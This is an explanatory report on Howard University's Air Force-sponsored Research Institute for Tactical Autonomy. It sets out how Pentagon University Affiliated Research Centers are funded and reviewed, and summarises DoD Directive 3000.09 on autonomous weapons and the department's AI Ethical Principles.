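# Howard University's Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy: its place among the Pentagon's university research centers and its relation to US policy on autonomous weapons

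## What a University Affiliated Research Center is, and how the older ones work

Howard University, in Washington, D.C., leads the Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy (RITA) for the US Air Force. RITA studies autonomous systems, which are machines that can act with little human supervision. When the Department of Defense (2023) announced the center on January 23, 2023, Howard became the first historically Black college or university (HBCU) to lead a University Affiliated Research Center (UARC).

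A UARC is a nonprofit research organization within a university that the Department of Defense has formally designated to maintain a research or engineering capability it considers essential. Fifteen universities have one, according to the department's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers (UARC)*. Many other universities do defense research under ordinary grants and contracts without having a UARC. The department can give a UARC work without competitive bidding, and in exchange the center accepts limits on what else it may do.

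### Why the department keeps research centers at universities

The oldest centers date from the Second World War. According to the department's list, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory dates to 1942, a similar laboratory at the University of Washington to 1943, and those at Penn State and the University of Texas to 1945. The department kept using them after the war, and in 1996 it created a formal status for such centers.

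Part of the reason is that the Department of Defense wants certain kinds of expertise available for decades, whether or not a project needs them this year. Penn State's laboratory, for example, has to maintain its knowledge of torpedo propulsion, which has almost no civilian market. The department also wants technical advice from people with no product to sell. Its *Engagement Guide* (2013), written for officials who might use the centers, describes UARCs as trusted advisers that work in the public interest and have no shareholders.

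Coleman's *Industry Day University Affiliated Research Center (UARC)* (2022), a briefing for institutions interested in the center that became RITA, describes the limits of UARC status. A UARC does not focus on basic research or on training a workforce. The slide calls the limit on workforce training ironic, presumably because the Air Force wanted the new center to do that training. The status also comes with no money, so all of a UARC's funding comes from offices that want specific work done and pay for it out of their regular budgets.

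### What makes a center a UARC

Under the Department of Defense's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010), a UARC must be a research organization within a college or university and must supply engineering, research or development capabilities that the department has defined as core. It must also receive, on average, more than $6 million a year from the department in contracts awarded without competition under one particular legal exception. The department takes the average over the length of the contract, up to five years. Centers established before fiscal year 2010 keep an older threshold of $2 million. A laboratory that receives more than $6 million a year without competition under a different exception does not qualify, because the department is not paying it to maintain an essential capability.

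A center can receive much less in a single year. *Federal obligations to University Affiliated Research Centers for research and experimental development*, a count of federal research money by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, shows that the department committed only $1.9 million in fiscal 2024 to the University of Alaska's center, which works on detecting nuclear tests. That is compatible with the rule, which concerns averages.

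The remaining requirement is a long-term strategic relationship, for which the department lists eight features:

- responsiveness to the sponsor's changing requirements
- comprehensive knowledge of the sponsor's requirements and problems
- broad access to information, including companies' proprietary data
- broad corporate knowledge
- independence and objectivity
- the ability to respond quickly
- current operational experience
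- freedom from real or perceived conflicts of interest

None of the eight comes with a way to measure it. Together they describe an insider who knows the sponsor's programs intimately but must stay objective about them.

Only the under secretary of defense for research and engineering can establish, transfer or terminate a UARC. A military service or defense agency that wants a new one must show a significant need for it and plan enough funding to meet the threshold for the first five years. The new center may not substantially duplicate an existing UARC without specific authorization. The service or agency must normally choose the university by competition, but the 2010 plan allows exceptions, such as for a university with a long record of defense work that no other can match.

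Each center has a primary sponsor, the service or agency formally responsible for it, and that sponsor can change. Utah State University's Space Dynamics Laboratory announced in *The Office of the Assistant Secretary of the Air Force for Space* (2025) that this Air Force office had replaced the Missile Defense Agency as its sponsor. RITA is therefore no longer the only UARC with an Air Force sponsor. The House Armed Services Committee's text for the fiscal 2027 defense bill would also move the University of Nebraska's center from Strategic Command to the Department of the Air Force.

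The department does not appear to have replaced the 2010 plan. The plan stays in effect by its own terms until superseded, and Coleman's briefing still presented it as official policy in 2022. Air Force guidance from January 2026 repeats the eight features almost word for word. The plan's titles are out of date, though. It puts the director of defense research and engineering in charge, but the under secretary has since replaced that official.

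### From the legal exception to a task order

Federal law normally requires the department to invite competing bids. An exception in the U.S. Code (2022) lets an agency award a sole-source contract, which goes to a chosen supplier without competition, when this is necessary "to establish or maintain an essential engineering, research, or development capability" at an educational or other nonprofit institution.

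The exception is now at 10 U.S.C. 3204(a)(3)(B). Older documents, including the 2010 plan, cite 2304(c)(3)(B), its number until a reorganization took effect on January 1, 2022. Coleman's briefing combines the new section number with the old lettering. The matching clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, was long numbered 6.302-3. Since February 1, 2026, the *Class Deviation*, a Department of War memorandum, has instructed defense contracting officers to use a revised text in which the clause is 6.103-3. Department of War is a name the Defense Department has also used since September 2025.

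To use the exception, the contracting officer must explain in writing what the agency needs and why the exception applies, determine that the expected cost is fair and reasonable, and list any other suppliers that wrote to express interest. As the code stood in 2022, a contract above $75 million also needed approval from the department's senior procurement executive or a high-ranking delegate.

The department may give a UARC work without competition only in the center's core competencies, an approved list of technical fields. The primary sponsor draws up the list with the center, and the under secretary's office approves it. An office that wants to give a UARC work must also explain why the center is the right performer for that task. Some of the competencies are loosely worded, which makes the list less restrictive. The last of the eight entries for the Johns Hopkins laboratory in the Department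 of Defense's 2013 guide covers mission-related and public-service research on any topic of importance to the department, provided that the research applies the other seven competencies.

The department funds work at a UARC through task orders, each a single funded assignment under a broader contract that sets only the terms and a spending ceiling. Under that contract, the department usually pays the center's costs plus a fixed fee. In March 2026, the Navy placed a $15.0 million order with Johns Hopkins for three years of missile research, according to *Advanced Missile Systems R&D Delivery Order to Johns Hopkins APL*, an entry on the contract-data site Govly. Any part of the department, not just the primary sponsor, may use any UARC for work within the center's core competencies, and the sponsor may not turn such work away without sufficient cause.

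About every five years, when the main contract comes up for renewal, the primary sponsor chairs a comprehensive review. It covers whether the center's core competencies are still relevant, whether its assigned tasks have stayed within them, and the center's conflict-of-interest policy. The 2013 guide adds the center's performance and whether its costs are reasonable. The sponsor sends its findings to the under secretary's office, which must approve them.

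### How an Air Force office places an order with Georgia Tech

The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Ordering Guide* (2026) shows how the procedure works in practice. It covers an electronic-warfare contract that the Air Force awarded in July 2019, with a ceiling of $1.53 billion over ten years. The institute's primary sponsor is the Army, so the Air Force is using another service's center.

If an Air Force program office wants to know how well a missile seeker holds up against a new kind of jamming, its program manager first contacts the small Air Force team that runs the contract, then submits an approval form, a statement of work and an acquisition strategy. The statement of work must define the output but leave the methods and number of hours to the institute. The team checks that the task falls within the institute's core competencies. The jamming study should pass, since those competencies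 include analyzing systems' vulnerability to countermeasures. The electronic-warfare branch's leaders hear a briefing on the request, and the head of electronic-warfare programs decides whether to approve it.

Next the program manager assembles a package that includes the funding document, market research and the government's own cost estimate. The team checks the package and passes it to the contracting officer, the only person who can commit the government to a contract. The institute has 30 days to write a proposal. The government then evaluates the proposal's technical merits, writes a price memorandum, negotiates with the institute and conducts several rounds of legal and policy review. If the milestones in the guide run one after another, they take a little over 130 days, so a sole-source order can still be slow. Once work begins, a monitor from the program office reports on the institute's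 performance every month.

The guide also has a list, expressly incomplete, of what the institute may not do under the contract. It may not:

- take over acquisition or business decisions that belong to the government
- hire contractor staff for the government's advisory and assistance work
- produce anything beyond the prototype stage
- buy materials, unless they are incidental to a service
- perform major engineering on equipment already in service
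- prepare detailed production designs
- manufacture production hardware
- place subcontracts with companies where it would serve mainly as a buying agent

Most of these exclusions keep the institute from taking work that companies would want. The rest keep it from making decisions that only officials may make, or stop an office from using the contract to avoid competition for ordinary purchases.

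### Conflicts of interest, and the difference from federally funded centers

A UARC may see companies' proprietary data and may be closely involved in decisions that affect those companies. Under the 2013 guide, UARC staff can prepare technical evaluations of bids and draft price negotiation memoranda under proper government supervision. Companies would be unlikely to accept a competitor in this role, so every UARC must have a policy on conflicts that arise from its own business relationships and conflicts between employees' private interests and official duties. A UARC can work for industry, but it must screen and document each proposal, and any capability it offers to one company must be offered equally to all.

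The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *2025 Annual Report* describes how the laboratory led a team of government and industry engineers that wrote a common standard for attaching sensors, jammers and radios to small uncrewed vehicles. Companies now build to that standard. If the laboratory also sold such equipment, competitors would suspect that it had written the rules in its own favor.

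The department limits what UARCs may compete for because of the same concern. A UARC may compete for science and technology work unless its contract forbids it. It generally may not bid against companies for development or production work that draws on expertise it built up under its sole-source contracts. Exceptions require a waiver from the department's research leadership.

The department also supports ten federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are independent nonprofit organizations such as the Aerospace Corporation and parts of the RAND Corporation. Like UARCs, they have primary sponsors and five-year reviews, and the same legal exception lets the department fund them without competition. But they face a stricter rule than UARCs, because the Federal Acquisition Regulation has long barred them from competing against other organizations for federal work, apart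 from the contract to run the center itself. Congress also caps their combined staff, currently at the equivalent of 6,053 full-time technical positions. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.77 sets out the formal rules for FFRDCs, while UARCs have the shorter 2010 plan.

A university center can be either an FFRDC or a UARC. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology has both Lincoln Laboratory, an FFRDC, and the Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies, a UARC.

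### Johns Hopkins and Georgia Tech

The Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) at Johns Hopkins is by far the largest UARC. In fiscal 2024 it received more than half of the defense research money that went to the fifteen centers, and about eleven times as much as the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI).

| | APL | GTRI |
|---|---|---|
| Primary sponsor | Navy | Army |
| Founding year in the department's list | 1942 | 1995 |
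| Core competencies | 8 | 17 |
| Defense R&D obligations, fiscal 2023 | $516.1 million | $84.5 million |
| Defense R&D obligations, fiscal 2024 | $833.6 million | $75.6 million |
| All federal R&D obligations, fiscal 2024 | $1,294.0 million | $110.7 million |
| Share of the fiscal 2024 total for experimental development | 86% | 63% |

The funding figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Those for the earlier year are from its table for fiscal 2023, and the last row is calculated from its *Federal obligations to University Affiliated Research Centers, by type of R&D*. An obligation is a legal commitment to pay. The tables count only money that agencies classed as research and development, so they may understate how much a center does for the department.

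APL's first seven competencies are:

- testing strategic weapon systems
- submarine security and survivability
- space science and engineering
- combat systems and guided missiles
- theater air defense and power projection
- information technology, including intelligence and cyber operations
- simulation, modeling and operations analysis

The eighth entry is a catch-all. Space work accounts for most of the gap between APL's defense money and its federal total, since NASA alone committed $424.3 million in fiscal 2024. *Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL)*, on the jobs site Built In, puts the laboratory's main Navy contract at up to $10.6 billion, with options running to August 2032.

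APL's engineers gained current operational experience, one of the eight features in the 2010 plan, by supporting Navy crews around the clock after attacks on ships in the Red Sea began in late 2023. In 2025 alone, they supplied more than 100 mission packages and 50 detailed analyses for ships with the Aegis missile defense system, some within hours of an engagement.

GTRI's list has more entries but covers a narrower range of subjects. Most entries relate to missiles, including their sensors and guidance, simulations of their final approach, and the radars that defend against them. Others cover cyber operations, software and secure communications. In 2013 the department's guide listed only the institute's Applied Systems Laboratory as the UARC, with sixteen competencies. The current list covers GTRI as a whole, and the Air Force's version of its competencies has gained an entry on communications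 and equipment maintenance decisions.

Neither center's official list includes autonomy as a separate field, although GTRI's includes automatic target recognition. But Coleman's briefing summarized APL's specialties as hypersonics, cybersecurity, spacecraft, AI and robotics, which is close to the subject the Air Force intended for its new center. Under the 2010 plan, officials had to either judge that the new center would not substantially duplicate APL or authorize the overlap. RITA was in any case much smaller, with $27.6 million in defense obligations in fiscal 2024, about a thirtieth of APL's.

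### The objection to awards without competition

An obvious complaint about UARCs is that their prices can be too high, because an office that orders from one has no rival bids to compare, and a contract that pays costs plus a fixed fee gives the center little reason to keep those costs down. Congress took up the issue in 1994, before UARC status formally existed, by requiring the department to produce a management plan for the major university centers. The plan had to include yearly ceilings on each center's funding and staff, steps to reduce future funding, and an evaluation of whether to open future contracts to competition. The department treats the 2010 plan as its response to that law, but the plan contains no ceilings and no evaluation of competitive award. It only allows the responsible official to set limits "if appropriate".

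The Department of Defense's 2013 guide defends sole-source awards by citing the value of a long relationship, the center's duty to maintain essential capabilities, and the work it gives up by not competing with industry. These are decent reasons for having such centers, but weaker ones for accepting a particular price on a particular order. To judge prices, the department relies on its own cost estimates and on negotiation, which can catch an inflated proposal but cannot show whether someone else would have done the job for less. The department normally holds one competition, when it selects the university. After that, the plan calls for a review at each renewal rather than another competition.

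The sponsor chairs that review. It helped write the core competencies whose relevance it now judges, and it may depend on the center for expertise it lacks in-house. The under secretary's office has to approve the findings and the other contracting offices take part, but the 2010 plan does not require a reviewer from outside the department.

Centers rarely lose their place. All thirteen universities that had a UARC in April 2013 still have one, although Maryland's is now a different center, for intelligence and security research instead of language study. This stability could be because the skills take decades to build, or because sponsors seldom judge their own centers unfavorably. The list alone is not enough to determine which.

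## How the Air Force set up RITA, 2022 to 2026

Victoria Coleman, the Air Force's chief scientist, and Tawanda Rooney, who was setting up the service's diversity office, came up with the idea for RITA. When they met, they realized that no HBCU or other minority-serving institution ran a UARC. They worked out a plan with colleagues, and the secretary of the Air Force approved it on March 25, 2022, according to the notes to Coleman's briefing.

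The secretary, Frank Kendall, announced the plan on June 27. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Start Tactical Autonomy Research Partnership With HBCUs*, he called AI a "gap in our suite of research institutes" and said he was focused on the threat of Chinese military modernization. The Air Force had no UARC of its own at the time.

The other aim was to build research capacity at HBCUs. Coleman told reporters that the Air Force understood the "historical inequities" and wanted to help the universities grow as well as get results from them, according to Nextgov's *Air Force looks to HBCUs to lead its first university applied research*. In the defense act for fiscal 2022, Congress had similarly directed the department to help minority-serving institutions compete for federal research money.

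These aims partly conflict. If the Air Force had wanted only the best autonomy research, it could have let every university compete. Instead, it limited the competition to HBCUs, accepting a smaller choice of bidders to build up universities that had received little defense money.

### What bidders had to offer

The Air Force published its call for proposals on September 6, 2022, with a deadline of November 7. The text, reprinted in SAM Daily's *Broad Agency Announcement for a HBCU led Tactical Autonomy University Affiliated Research* (2022), required the lead university to have a rating of at least R2, or "high research activity", in the Carnegie Classification, a widely used ranking of American universities by research activity. R1 is the highest level. Of more than 100 HBCUs, eleven had an R2 rating and none had an R1:

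- Clark Atlanta University
- Florida A&M University
- Howard University
- Jackson State University
- Morgan State University
- North Carolina A&T State University
- Prairie View A&M University
- Southern University and A&M College
- Tennessee State University
- Texas Southern University
- University of Maryland Eastern Shore

Bidders had to show existing research capabilities in autonomy. They had to offer basic and applied research on it and a way to turn the results into something the military could use. The Air Force expected to fund mostly applied research, which addresses a recognized need.

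The winner also had to form and lead a consortium of HBCUs. According to Coleman's slides, the center needed a modern facility for autonomy research, a strong team of researchers, and partnerships with businesses and government offices that could bring the technology into service. At least one consortium member had to move from R2 to R1. Bidders had to plan how the consortium would govern itself, divide its money and remove a member that failed to improve after a warning. The center's Air Force money could go only to HBCUs, although other universities could take part through existing awards or relationships.

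The education programs called for in the slides were to run from kindergarten through postdoctoral training. They were to include courses for people already working in the field and lessons on the ethical, social, safety and security risks of autonomous systems. This was a lot for a center with a planned budget of $12 million a year, and much of it was the kind of workforce training that UARCs do not normally focus on.

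### One competition, then orders without outside bids

Four offers came in, according to the award notice reproduced in AFCEA's *Tactical Autonomy Research*, so at most four of the eleven eligible universities bid to lead the center. Howard's selection became public on January 23, 2023.

The Air Force relied on two exceptions to the normal competition rules. The first, which UARCs generally depend on, is for essential research capabilities. The second is for awards authorized by another law, in this case one that let the department limit certain research and education funding to HBCUs. Federal contract data therefore classifies the award as full and open competition "after exclusion of sources", meaning that the Air Force held a competition but most universities could not enter it.

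Once Howard had the contract, the Air Force could give it tasks without seeking outside bids. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Howard University selected to lead 15th University Affiliated Research Center* describes some selection within the consortium. The laboratory, which handles the contract, collects research topics mainly from its own specialists in AI and autonomy. Howard presents the topics to the other members, which choose among them and submit proposals, and the laboratory's technical staff help decide which proposals go ahead. This process can reject a weak proposal, but a university outside the consortium cannot offer a better or cheaper one.

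### How much money RITA gets

The amount most often quoted, $90 million, is the contract's ceiling. The Air Force does not have to order that much, and RITA gets money only when the Air Force commits funds to a task order.

According to Coleman's slides, the ceiling was about $90 million, but the Air Force planned to spend an estimated $60 million, or $12 million a year for five years. *Howard University Will Be Lead Institution for New Research Center* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023) gives the same annual amount. Nextgov had reported that two offices under the secretary of defense would each add $2 million a year, but the Air Force told a prospective bidder who asked about extra money that the total was $12 million a year.

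Howard has used a larger figure. The Dig, the university's news site, said in *Howard University Awarded $90 Million Contract by Air Force, DOD to Establish* that Howard would receive $18 million annually, which is the ceiling divided by five. The site later reported that RITA was receiving that amount. Mobley wrote more carefully in *R1*, an article in Howard's magazine, that spending "may total up to $90 million".

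The first task order was for $2,967,271, which the news site ExecutiveGov reported as $2.95 million. The most detailed source for the total since then is HigherGov's *FA955023D0001*, an entry on a commercial site that republishes federal contract data. By about March 2026, with 62 percent of the contract's term over, the Air Force had placed orders worth $27.4 million and committed $13.6 million of that. At the planned rate, it would have committed about $37 million by then.

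Running the center has taken a good deal of the money. HigherGov's *FA955023D0001-FA955023F0002* lists a separate order for RITA's management, worth up to $14.2 million over five years. The Air Force had committed $8.4 million to it as of a slightly later version of the data. High management costs early on are not surprising, since a new center has to hire staff and set up its finances, computers and security before it can do much research, but they leave less for research than the headline figures suggest.

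These numbers are hard to reconcile with the $27.6 million that the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics recorded for RITA in fiscal 2024 alone, which is about twice what HigherGov shows for the whole contract. That figure is very close to the full value of all the task orders, so the Air Force may have reported what the orders were worth instead of what it had committed so far. Grants or contracts outside the main one could also explain some of the difference. One paragraph on HigherGov describes the full $27.4 million as obligated, but the site's table and its figure of 15 percent of the ceiling both match the lower amount.

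A UARC must average more than $6 million a year in sole-source work, or more than $30 million over a five-year contract. If HigherGov's lower figure is right, the Air Force would have to commit over $16 million more before the contract ends for RITA to reach that average. RITA nearly reached the five-year minimum in one year if the statistical count is right.

### The consortium and its leaders

Howard leads eight other HBCUs: Bowie State, Delaware State, Florida Memorial, Hampton, Jackson State, Norfolk State, Tougaloo and Tuskegee. Of these, only Jackson State could have bid to lead the center in 2022. The Air Force let HBCUs with lower research ratings join more than one bid, and it can approve new members at any time.

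Florida Memorial's current status in RITA is slightly unclear. RITA's 2026 facilities page offers a video tour of only the other eight universities, though an unfinished version of the page had included Florida Memorial. In August 2026, however, RITA's home page still referred to nine collaborating universities. Florida Memorial is therefore probably still a member and missing only from the video, although the home page may be out of date.

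RITA's first executive director was Danda Rawat, a Howard engineering professor who also led the university's data science and cybersecurity center. Sonya Smith, a mechanical and aerospace engineer, had taken over by April 2024, when *AFRL chief scientists welcome HBCU partners to advance tactical autonomy* (Sprague, 2024) identified her as director. She still held the post in August 2026.

### What "tactical autonomy" covers

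The Air Force defined the subject before it chose Howard. In Coleman's slides, tactical autonomy means autonomous systems that act with the "delegated and bounded authority of humans" to carry out short-term actions in support of a longer-term strategy. For example, if a commander assigned several drones to watch a road for an hour, the drones might choose their own routes and divide up the work, but they could not go elsewhere or take on a different mission. The definition does not specify how much authority people may delegate, and does not rule out authority to use weapons.

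RITA's research follows three lines, which the Air Force also chose in advance. The first is trust in mission autonomy. Military users need to know what a system will do, but common machine-learning methods can behave unpredictably, and no mathematical framework guarantees that they will be correct. Trust in this sense requires people to form accurate expectations of a machine and be willing to depend on it. The slides also include machine ethics, the attempt to make machines reason ethically, but only on the assumption that autonomous systems are capable of moral agency. The slides give no argument for this large assumption.

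Collaboration between platforms concerns how vehicles and other systems work together, including old equipment with new. The slides connect this to mosaic warfare, in which a force spreads its functions across many crewed and uncrewed systems rather than a few. The aim is an affordable "adaptive kill web", a flexible network for finding and attacking targets. The Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy's *Capabilities brief* (2025) gives as examples the Air Force's next fighter program and the uncrewed aircraft meant to accompany fighters.

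The remaining line of research, human-machine teaming, covers how people and machines divide work when a machine may be a subordinate, a peer or even a supervisor. If operators have to watch an unreliable system constantly, the military gains little from its autonomy. One of the briefing's notes compares this to elevator operators, who kept their jobs for over a century partly because people doubted that elevators were reliable. In answer to a question, the Air Force said that its strategy did not assume systems would run without a human involved, and that the right level of oversight was a research topic.

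Howard lists six areas of interest in The Dig's *Building the UARC*:

- better awareness of what is happening across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace
- less mental workload for people who operate autonomous systems
- protection of forces through defensive autonomy
- cyber defense
- logistics
- automated movement and maneuver

None of the six mentions choosing or attacking targets, and several would be useful outside the military. But the kill web in the Air Force's slides shows that the sponsor had combat uses in mind. The 2025 brief lists three more products that RITA wants to deliver: AI models that users can update, real-time estimates of trust, and ways for different autonomous systems to work together. It also reports more than 25 active task-order projects in the center's second year.

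### RITA next to Johns Hopkins and Georgia Tech

By the department's dates, RITA is 81 years younger than the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and 28 years younger than the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI). It is also far smaller. Even by the higher, statistical count, RITA received a little over a third as much defense research money as GTRI in fiscal 2024. According to HigherGov's *HQ085425D0001 HQ085425FE028*, a single order to APL in August 2025 was worth up to $83.9 million, which is nearly RITA's five-year ceiling.

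RITA also has a narrower assignment than either of the older centers, covering one subject with three research lines. It advertises expertise in fields as varied as photonics and biomedical informatics, but this reflects what professors at its member universities study, not necessarily what the Air Force pays RITA to work on.

The largest practical difference may be organizational. APL and GTRI each belong to one university, while RITA is based at Howard and spreads its research among faculty and students on several campuses. The department has used this arrangement before, at the Systems Engineering Research Center led by Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey. The arrangement gives RITA more people and laboratories than Howard has alone, but someone has to coordinate them, and each campus may need its own arrangements for sensitive work. RITA did not need staff with security clearances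 at first, but an Air Force manager said in 2023 that planning for clearances and a secure workspace had to begin immediately, because applied research can involve classified information.

RITA also started with much less military contact to build on. Sprague reported that when its researchers visited Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in April 2024, all of the students and most of the professors were on a military installation for the first time. At that time, APL's engineers were already helping Navy crews respond to attacks in the Red Sea.

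### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Howard became an R1 university in February 2025, the only HBCU with that rating. This nominally met the Air Force's goal of moving one consortium member from R2 to R1 within five years.

RITA had little to do with Howard's R1 rating. The rating was based on fiscal 2023, when Howard spent just under $85 million on research and awarded 96 research doctorates, according to Mobley. R1 status required at least $50 million and 70 doctorates. RITA's contract started only on January 31, 2023, with an order of about $3 million, so Howard would have qualified without it. The criteria had also become simpler. Before they changed, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that Howard would qualify under the new rules and had held R1 status from 1987 to 2005.

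Progress at the other eight universities is a better test of the Air Force's plan. The U.S. Department of Education's *2025 HBCU Carnegie Classifications* (2025) lists Delaware State and Hampton as R2 universities, though they were not among the eleven at that level in 2022. RITA probably does not explain their change either, since fiscal 2023 was too early for the center to have made much difference.

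The Air Force remained the sponsor through 2025. In its review of that year, the Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy (RITA) reported a program review with its sponsors in March and a new autonomy laboratory at Norfolk State in October, but no change in sponsorship or funding. RITA could lose funding in fiscal 2027. The budget request for that year would cut the Air Force's applied research by $338 million, according to Aerospace America, and the Air Force planned to fund RITA mainly through applied research. However, this is only a request, and the cut might not affect a center this small.

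Work under the contract is due to end on January 31, 2028. The Air Force must decide whether to recertify the center for another five years, which it can do without a new competition. Bruce Jones, then Howard's vice president for research, said in 2023 that success in the first five years could keep the center at the university "in perpetuity".

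## The department's rules on autonomous weapons and responsible AI, 2012 to 2026

The department reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, on January 25, 2023, two days after announcing Howard's selection. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, had issued the original in November 2012. That summer the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, had urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Neither version of the directive bans autonomous weapons, but both are meant to prevent failures, such as those caused by jamming or coding errors, that could lead a weapon to attack unintended targets.

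The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept most of the earlier policy. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change". It mainly added a flowchart for working out whether a weapon needs senior approval, a working group to support the officials who give that approval, and a requirement that AI in weapons follow the department's AI Ethical Principles. The working group draws on the policy, research, acquisition, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff. Only federal employees and active-duty service members may join.

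### Which weapons the directive covers

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone turns it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no further action by an operator. The category includes operator-supervised weapons, which can attack without an operator's approval but let an operator step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, control when it fires and steer itself to the target. The operator can select a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a broad category, such as a model of tank. For example, a missile is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out five tanks on a road and it guides itself to them. It is autonomous if the operator sends it to search a valley for any tank of a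 given model.

Sometimes the category depends on how people use the weapon. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when other vehicles may be in view. The directive counts these as semi-autonomous if operators follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets.

None of the three definitions mentions AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that they rest mainly on the operator's role, not on the technology's sophistication. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes a defense official as saying that not all autonomous weapons would use AI.

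The directive excludes:

- cyber capabilities, however autonomous
- vehicles, vessels and aircraft that carry no weapons
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- munitions that have no guidance, or that an operator steers by hand, for example with a laser or a wire
- any other autonomous system that is not a weapon

These exclusions put many military uses of autonomy outside the directive. For example, it doesn't cover an unarmed drone that searches for enemy vehicles, even if a missile fired from elsewhere then destroys the vehicles it finds.

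### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It does not mean that a human must approve each strike, although people often read it that way. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

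A ship's captain might turn on an automatic defense system because missiles could arrive faster than the crew could approve each shot. The captain judges the threat, the surroundings and how long the system should run, and the system then selects which missile to shoot down. That level of human judgment may be appropriate at sea but far too low in a crowded city, and the directive sets no minimum for either case. It does require the people who authorize or operate such weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

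### The two senior reviews

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The first review mostly covers designs and plans, and the second covers whether the finished weapon and its operators are ready.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
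| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and doctrine allow it |
| Time and place | The design keeps attacks within intended limits; otherwise the weapon stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use take account of it | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, with monitoring for changes in conditions, data and use |
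| Testing | Plans exist for testing in realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance in such conditions and shown that engineers can correct unintended behavior quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate item | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| AI, if any | Plans exist to follow the AI Ethical Principles | Deployment and use will follow the principles |
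| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Formal development starts after engineers have matured the technology and reduced its main risks. Fielding means operational use, not tests, exercises or experiments. Early research on an autonomous weapon therefore needs neither the approval for formal development nor the approval for fielding.

An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This rule matters for weapons that use machine learning because a software update could change how they choose targets without visibly changing the hardware.

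The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that they target only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer

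An exempt weapon skips senior approval but must still pass the ordinary acquisition process, legal review and testing. Commanders must get senior approval before using it in a way the exemption does not cover. For instance, a crew could not use a system exempted for shooting down incoming missiles to target soldiers without that approval.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate rules on testing and the law of war. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. Another law requires it to report to the defense committees every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

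According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed as of March 2026 whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge whether the reviews are strict or a formality.

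### Testing and controls

The directive's testing rules cover semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, whether or not they need senior review. Engineers must check that the hardware and software meet their specifications and suit their purpose. Testers must then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary and analyze any unanticipated behavior that emerges. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms with new data.

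Testing continues after the weapon enters service. Software changes require new tests to confirm they have not degraded critical safety features. If an update gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a different search mode, the department's head of operational testing can order tests of its behavior in that state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require retesting the whole system.

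The directive sets no numerical standard for any of this. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but does not specify them. It also defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. The definition needs to account for the mission, because otherwise a weapon that never fired would meet it best, but it leaves officials to decide what is acceptable.

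The rules on controls are more concrete. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by clearly showing which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the underlying technology and data. The services must certify that operators have had the training they need to exercise judgment over the use of force.

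### The AI Ethical Principles and the 2022 plan

The secretary of defense adopted the AI Ethical Principles in February 2020 for all of the department's AI, not just weapons. The 2023 directive restates them:

- Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
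- Traceable: relevant personnel understand the technology well enough, with the help of auditable methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each AI capability has well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: the AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people or the system itself can shut it down if it misbehaves.

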